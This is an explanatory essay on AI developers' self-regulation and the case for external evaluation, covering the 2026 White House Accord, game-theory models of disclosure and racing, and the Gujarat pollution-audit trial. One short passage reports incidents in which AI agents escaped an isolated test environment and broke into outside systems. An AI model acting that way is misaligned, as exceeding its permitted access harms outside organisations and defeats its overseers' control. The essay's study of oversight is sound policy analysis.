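# Self-regulation by AI developers and the case for external evaluation

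## What self-regulation of AI means and which roles it combines

Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce the rules for their own conduct, alone or through a body they run. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly concerns frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The United States, where most of them are based, has no federal licensing or mandatory safety testing for their models. The developers therefore decide which dangers to test for, how much danger is too much, and whether their own products exceed that limit.

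Critics of self-regulation object mainly to the combination of roles. A frontier developer competes for customers and investors, writes the safety rules it follows, judges the risks of its own models, and tells the public that those risks are acceptable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly done all four.

### Four roles in one company

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece drawing on reporting by The New York Times and Reuters, put the amount to be raised at more than $100 billion and the company's valuation near $2 trillion. It also cited reported commitments of at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of them non-cancellable. A company that must pay most of that money whatever happens needs revenue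 on schedule, and a safety finding that delays a model also delays that revenue.

Under self-regulation, the company that builds an AI model also writes the safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) counted both among the industry's "serious efforts". In such a framework, the developer names a capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, decides what evidence would show that a model has it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. Nobody outside the company has to approve the threshold.

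Someone then has to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. Developers usually record that judgement in a risk report, their written assessment of their models' dangers; a system card is the version they publish with a single model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for public release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. The company instead gave access to partners it had picked, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. Persuasion's *The case for AI regulation* (2026), a polemic, stressed that Anthropic made this decision alone. Critics of self-regulation mostly grant that the decision was cautious, but they complain that a different chief executive could have decided the other way, with no one in a position to object.

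Finally, the company speaks to the public about the risk that remains. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay calling for binding law that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter in an October interview with Politico, where he argued for lighter regulation because "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quoted the remark and asked whether people in Altman's position can safely be left to decide that balance.

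None of these roles is unusual on its own. Drug companies also compete, run trials on their own products and advertise the results. But they run those trials under a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration set, a contrast Hatheway (2026) drew in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Frontier AI differs because the company both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

### Checking the models and making the rules

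An evaluation is a test or investigation of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual form, in which researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure skill in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and others examine the company's safety procedures. The developer uses the results to fix problems and tests the model again before deciding whether to release it. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking, for example, the developer may train it to refuse certain requests from the general public.

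The science of testing AI systems is weak, as both the companies and outside researchers admit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. An outside evaluator running the same poor tests would therefore miss the same problems.

An audit is narrower and more demanding than an evaluation. In an audit, an outside party checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that is not public. A researcher who queries a released chatbot and publishes the answers has done an evaluation. To audit the company, the researcher would also need its internal test records and a standard to compare them with.

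External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that do either kind of work. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* says that Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the nonprofit in 2022. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC (2026) reported, while the leading developers employ thousands. Large consultancies have also entered the field. Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

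Under plain self-regulation, AI companies make their own rules. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body makes binding rules for its members, and a government agency oversees that body. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google has proposed a looser arrangement for frontier AI. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, outlined an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify audits, but the audits would remain voluntary.

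Under public regulation, the state sets obligations and enforces them. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose models. According to Just Security's summary, the Act requires providers to document what their models can do and take steps to reduce systemic risks. In 2026, Amodei called for a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical testing of frontier models.

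### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 Accord

The present arrangement began as a temporary measure. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House on safety, security and trust. One was to test models before release, partly with outside experts. The companies meant the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* quoted this clause and warned that such rules might take a long time to arrive in the United States. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, welcomed the safeguards but told Common Dreams that voluntary promises were not enough for companies of this size.

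Days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing good practice. At the time, it had an advisory board and a planned library of solutions but no concrete targets for judging whether it was working (Marketplace, *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?*, 2023).

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This went well beyond the 2023 text because it committed companies, in principle, to stopping. But each company could set its own thresholds, so the system came to depend mainly on safety frameworks that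 the companies wrote themselves.

Governments have intervened to some extent. California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring some transparency from frontier developers. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order letting federal agencies vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, although Newsday (2026) noted that developers could decline to take part. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the pattern as case-by-case intervention without published rules. "Self-regulation"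 therefore fairly describes how safety standards are written in the United States, although the companies have always faced some government pressure.

Several incidents then made the issue urgent. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of outside organisations. In September, Amodei called for slower development and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman quickly endorsed the idea.

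On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI in general; Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

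The text fills one page. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the wording that IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reproduced, and asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it follows human intentions and values) during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the model itself;
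- an internal team with the power to check that those controls work and to get problems fixed;
- "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the safeguards are working;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the process and receive the reports of internal and external reviewers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

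Only the Accord's auditor clause departs from plain self-regulation, and it is weak. CNBC found no answer to who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the audited company's own board. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

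### The thesis and the case against it

Wheeler stated the general claim in the title of a September 2026 piece, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, about the need to make AI companies consider the public interest in their decisions. Wheeler put it more briefly as "Power does not regulate itself" in *The empty national AI policy framework*.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached the same conclusion from inside a company. Both sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, and both left after he returned within days. They argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They regarded OpenAI as the most favourable case for self-governance, because a nonprofit board held formal power over the business. Their account is not neutral, since they were on the losing side of the dispute.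 But the public sequence of events fits their claim that formal power over a company can fail when investors and staff want something else.

In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, compared the AI companies' offers with the oversight initiatives that Meta began around 2018, which in her view served mainly to hold off government scrutiny. She added that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies.

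Some of the people who run the companies agree. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", Amodei wrote in the November essay that Stanton reported. He argued that even if most developers behave well, one that doesn't is enough to endanger the public. He had given another reason in a 2025 television interview, saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions. He answered "No one" when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman.

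People often conflate these arguments, which support different remedies. If the problem is one reckless competitor, making every developer follow rules written by the better companies might be enough. Those rules would not address Toner and McCauley's worry that profit also distorts the judgement of well-meaning companies. Addressing that worry would require someone else to check each company's findings. If the problem is that nobody elected these executives, even an accurate and honest risk report would not solve it.

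Defenders of self-regulation argue that AI companies know the most about AI. A White House official made this case to Curi (2026) for *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, saying, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Hatheway, a critic, reported figures that support the premise. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. An adviser to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's peer-review body, made a stronger case in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). The adviser said that peer review worked in the nuclear industry because the industry supplied the best experts, and that inspection by people who do not know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". This is a good argument for putting industry engineers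 on inspection teams, but a weaker one for letting a company inspect itself, because the nuclear firms sent their experts to inspect one another.

The other main argument is about speed. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* warned that a federal safety standard written in a hurry could be irrelevant within months. It also noted that developers recoup much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, so a slow approval process could be ruinous. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) covered an exchange in which Sacks, a technology investor and Trump ally, mocked the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Wheeler conceded in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) that lawmakers tend to define tomorrow by what they know today, although he still thought rules necessary.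 The argument from speed is strongest against detailed technical requirements fixed in law, and weaker against an outside evaluator who can change the tests as the models change.

The White House prefers that industry find ways to police itself, and Trump has praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". The official who spoke to Curi responded to the companies' warnings by saying that if they find the situation so dire, they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". They do have the legal right, but a developer that throttles its models alone loses customers to developers that do not.

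## Theory: why a company's word about its own product is hard to rely on

A developer may release too early to avoid losing customers to less careful rivals, but even a developer without rivals has a reason to do so if other people would bear most of the cost of an accident. Economists call such a cost, which falls on people other than the decision-maker, an externality.

### Who pays for an accident

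Suppose a company can earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early. The early release carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost society $10 billion, of which the company would bear $500 million. The company's expected cost is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million, which is less than the $100 million it would gain, so it releases the model early. Society's expected cost is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, which is twice the company's gain, so the company should have waited.

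The company in this example can know the 2% accident risk exactly, publish it, and still make the wrong decision for everyone else. It would release at any accident probability below 20%, the point at which its own expected cost reaches 100, while the limit for society is 1%. A company that writes its own safety threshold therefore has a reason to set it far too high.

The example leaves out what customers gain from having the model sooner, which can change the result. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a single company's incentives match society's when the harm to others divided by the company's own liability equals the benefit to customers divided by the company's profit. In the example, others bear 9,500 and the company 500, a ratio of 19. If customers gained 1,900 from the extra month, 19 times the company's profit, society's limit would also be 20%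 and there would be no conflict. At a 2% risk, a gain to customers of just over 100 would justify the release.

So externalities don't prove that AI companies always release too early. For everyday faults, such as wrong answers or buggy code, the benefit to users may well outweigh the harm to others. The argument that companies release too early is much stronger for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. A pandemic could cost other people thousands of times what any company could pay, and getting access a month earlier seems unlikely to be worth that much to customers.

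### What the company knows and outsiders do not

In practice, the public also has to take the 2% on trust. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) noted that the details needed to judge a model's risk are either proprietary or "tacit knowledge held by insiders".

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make at no expense and a listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in equilibrium reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The messages become more informative as their interests get closer.

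Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants precautions that match the danger, while the company, which pays for them, wants them 0.1 lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the public believed exact figures, the company would understate the danger by 0.1. Once the public learned to correct for this, the company would understate it by more, and exact figures would become useless.

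The company can credibly use two words, "low" for any danger below 0.7 and "high" for anything above. The public responds to "low" with precautions of 0.35, the average of that range, and to "high" with precautions of 0.85. A company whose model sits exactly at 0.7 wants precautions of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the words. Companies with safer models prefer "low" and those with more dangerous models prefer "high", so both words are honest. But a model at 0.05 and a model at 0.65 get the same description. If the company wanted precautions set 0.25 or more below its model's danger, its statements would give the public no information.

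According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a company could tell the public everything if their interests matched exactly, but nothing useful if their interests were directly opposed. AI companies are somewhere in between. They don't want a disaster either, so their warnings and reassurances deserve some weight. They deserve least weight on fine distinctions, such as whether a model is just above or just below a threshold.

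Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies will reveal the truth even if no law requires it, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four companies have models with accident risks of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and each can prove its figure. If all four keep quiet, the public assumes the average, 2.5%, so the companies at 1% and 2% do better by publishing. The public then infers that a silent company is at 3% or 4%, so the company at 3% publishes as well. Only the worst company stays silent, and the public can infer that its risk is 4%.

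The argument depends on companies being able to prove their figures. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that Grossman and Milgrom assumed a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, whereas in cheap talk it can lie at no direct cost. If outsiders cannot check the figures, the company at 4% can also publish "1%", and the honest company's figure loses its value. An honest company should then want a checker the public believes, because it has the most to gain from being told apart from the others.

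Unravelling can fail even when companies can prove their results. A company that never ran a test has nothing to disclose, so the public can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or none. A company can also choose not to test. Unravelling also requires the public to be suspicious of silence, and often it isn't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports on a simple game in which some players held private information and others had to guess it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not sceptical enough when they heard nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The public gets very little feedback of that kind about catastrophic AI risk. The problem also arises outside AI. Sellers' failure to disclose voluntarily is one of the main questions in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*,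 a review by Dranove and Jin (2010).

To see how much selective reporting matters, suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a test detects 8 in 10 of those with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and miss 20.

- If companies report every alarm, 920 models pass and 20 of them are dangerous. A pass leaves a 2.2% risk.
- If companies suppress half the alarms, 960 models appear to pass and 60 of them are dangerous, which is 6.3%.
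- If companies suppress every alarm, all 1,000 appear to pass and the risk is 10%, the same as before anyone tested anything.

Suppressing half the alarms raises the risk as much as switching to a test that catches only 4 in 10 dangerous models. Even a perfect test would leave a risk of 5.3% if companies suppressed half its alarms, more than double the risk that the flawed test leaves when companies report honestly. Outside evaluators could therefore reduce the risk even if they used the same weak tests as the companies, as critics complain they would. They would miss the same 20 dangerous models, but they could make sure that the public heard about the other 80.

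### What competition adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

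A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by *se*ε/μ. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*.

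More teams and more enmity both raise the danger. A larger μ lowers it, since skill then counts for more and skimping on safety gains a team less. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
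|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up, and in a close race that means taking almost no precautions. Adding teams usually increases the danger, although it can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own.

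*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) revises this picture with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more they spend on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the economists' public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. On this account, executives who warn about AI while building it as fast as they can may be sincere.

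Choi and colleagues found that competing firms deploy too early when the first mover has a large advantage. But if one firm's release shows its rivals whether their own similar technology is safe, each may prefer to let another go first, which can lead to too little early deployment.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the effect of the externality from that of the contest. The paper considers three companies that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another month's delay lowers the total risk of catastrophe (the cumulative hazard), and Gan asks how large the reduction must be before a company accepts the delay. Under a common rule for all three, the industry accepts a month's delay if it cuts the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which just covers the cost of waiting for profits. A company racing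 the others requires a cut of 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because the company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because delay improves its rivals' chances of winning the market.

In Gan's main scenario, racing companies pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule lengthens that stage to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. These figures are not forecasts, and the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk from racing starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest explains less than half the gap on average.

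Gan's model also implies that outside checks will not be enough. Gan applied it to the White House Accord, which asks for audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would offset part of the added safety by racing faster. An honest auditor can correct what the public believes about an AI model without changing what a company loses by waiting. Thomas reported that Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped a safety guarantee.

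People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which safe development moves a player one step and unsafe development one and a half, with a prize for whoever is ahead at the end. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. However, that option also gave a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player did. The experimenters built in this temptation, so the game can show when people give in to it but not how strong it is for a real company.

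### When self-interest keeps a company careful

Reputation is the most familiar reason to trust a company's word. Suppose that hiding a bad test result gains a company 100, and that being found out would cost it 1,000 in future business. Disclosing the result is then more profitable if the chance of exposure is above 10%. Reputation therefore encourages honesty about faults that millions of users would notice within days, but does so poorly for a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, because the public may see no sign of that ability until somebody uses it. A company also has less reason to protect its future reputation if it expects its survival to depend on winning the AI race.

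Liability addresses the externality directly by making a company pay for the harm it causes. In the opening example, the company would hold back if it expected to pay more than 5,000 of the 10,000 in damage, because 2% of 5,000 is the 100 it gains by releasing. But Thomas argued that AI developers will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they could not pay for one. Insurance only partly solves this problem. Thomas noted that the pool of all private American nuclear insurers offers policies of $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

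This objection is weaker for a company valued at about $2 trillion, as Anthropic was in the autumn of 2026. Such a company could pay for a very large accident, so liability should give it a real incentive to avoid harms short of catastrophe. Courts would still need evidence of what the company knew. Choi and colleagues also found that competition can lead companies to release products too early, even when liability aligns their joint interests with society's.

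Rivals may also restrain themselves because a disaster would ruin them all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this argument in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β.

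Firms can either race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping to the speed of safety research. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how hazardous racing is:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both possible.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

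With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries for λ are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone, because a firm that slows down while its rival races loses its lead. When λ is above 1, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

This argument supports self-regulation at high levels of risk, where critics are most worried, but only under demanding conditions. The disaster has to destroy the companies themselves, so the argument gives little reassurance about an accident that kills many people and leaves the developers in business. Both firms have to agree on how large the risk is, and real developers don't. The model also has only two firms, whereas five AI developers and a chipmaker signed the Accord.

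Each firm also has to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh considered the case in which a new model stays hidden inside a company for some time before release, so a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Over a middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short. They suggested shortening it with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, information made races more dangerous. The results seem to conflict because teams in that model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what others do, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up and need information to do it. AI companies adjust their plans constantly, so the newer assumption fits them better.

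It is less clear whether one careful company can start this by itself. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's main scenario rivals do slow down, but only from 50% to 35% of computing power, which achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. A promise that a company can drop when it becomes expensive would presumably achieve less.

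### Self-regulation under threat of law

Companies may also regulate themselves to avoid a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains the economics. Citizens who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. An industry can prevent the campaign by adopting voluntary limits just strict enough that a law is no longer worth the effort. Both sides can benefit, since the public gets some protection without paying for a political fight. But the industry has no reason to do more than the threat of a law requires, so its limits will be weak if that threat is weak.

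In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended that regulators start with persuasion and escalate through warnings and fines to revoking a company's licence. They argued that most companies will cooperate at the persuasion stage if they believe the regulator will escalate if they don't. They would let companies write their own rules if the state approved and enforced them. They also wanted public-interest groups to see the information that the regulator sees, to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to check.

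In the United States, the later stages are mostly missing for frontier AI. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, pointed out that the June 2026 executive order on vetting models expressly says it cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. The export controls on Anthropic's models that month and the state transparency laws still pose some threat. But a threat improves companies' behaviour only if they know how to avoid it, and federal intervention without published rules gives them little guidance on that.

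Regulators also need to know whether companies are doing what they agreed to do. Koonin is pessimistic about checking AI development from a distance, because a company training a large model on rented computers looks much like one forecasting the weather. But Koonin accepts that a government can require transparency from companies within its own borders. Most frontier developers are in the United States, so the main obstacle to verifying their claims is lack of access. Nearly every mechanism that might make self-regulation work depends on that access. A false safety claim hurts a company's reputation only if someone exposes it, and a court can award damages only on evidence. Even rivals who would all prefer to go slower need to be able to see that the others are slowing down.

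## Experiments on who chooses and pays the checker

An outsider with full access to a company may still write a false report, especially if the company can hire someone more lenient next time. Economists tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, by changing the way about half of 473 factories got their pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the new system removed most false reports and that the factories then polluted less.

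### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies also do for financial audits and most credit ratings. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit firms needed certified teams, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

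Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants had all told them that the reports were unreliable.

The trial ran in 2009 and 2010. A control group of 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed it in four ways:

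- They picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

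Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some control plants. Their results differed most from the auditors' for particulates, the fine solid matter in boiler smoke. Control auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors had simply written down a safe-looking number.

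Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% in the treatment group. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and adjusting for this reduces the improvement from 23 percentage points to 19.

Treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the control group's. J-PAL, the research network whose members ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

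The improvement came from the worst polluters, which risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report. When the regulator acted against plants at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off their power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants just over the limit.

### Which change made the difference

The trial cannot show whether paying auditors from a central fund would work without the other changes. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor paid from a central fund would want a reputation for leniency. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent them.

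The data rule out the explanation that the treatment plants simply got more honest auditors. Several audit firms worked for both groups at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant.

The evidence for the accuracy bonus is weaker. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the treatment group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the control group. But every treatment auditor became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed between the two years could have caused the rise.

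Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to J-PAL, from 2015 software assigned auditors at random and plants paid them a fixed price. Plants still paid for their audits, but they could no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which had supported the trial, reported that the independent on-site rechecks had still not begun by 2019. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence on how well Gujarat's version works.

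*The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), a blog post about putting such schemes into practice, called the tested design too demanding for weak public agencies and argued that a trial of audits without the second layer of checks would have been more useful. This criticism is fair for a regulator responsible for about 20,000 plants. It is weaker for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers and rechecking a fifth of the tests should be manageable.

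India's 2025 national audit rules left the conflict of interest partly in place. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* described a process for assigning projects to auditors at random. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the government left the method of payment to later guidelines.

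### Bias without dishonesty

A checker can be biased even while sincerely trying to get the answer right, unlike an auditor who knowingly makes up a pollution reading. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this kind of bias in 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. They gave each auditor five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company they were judging had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

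Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. They had no money at stake and never met a client. The effect was modest and only just statistically significant. The auditors' own valuations also favored the side they imagined working for, but that difference could have been due to chance.

In a second experiment, 112 paid volunteers played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1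 million, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the panel's.

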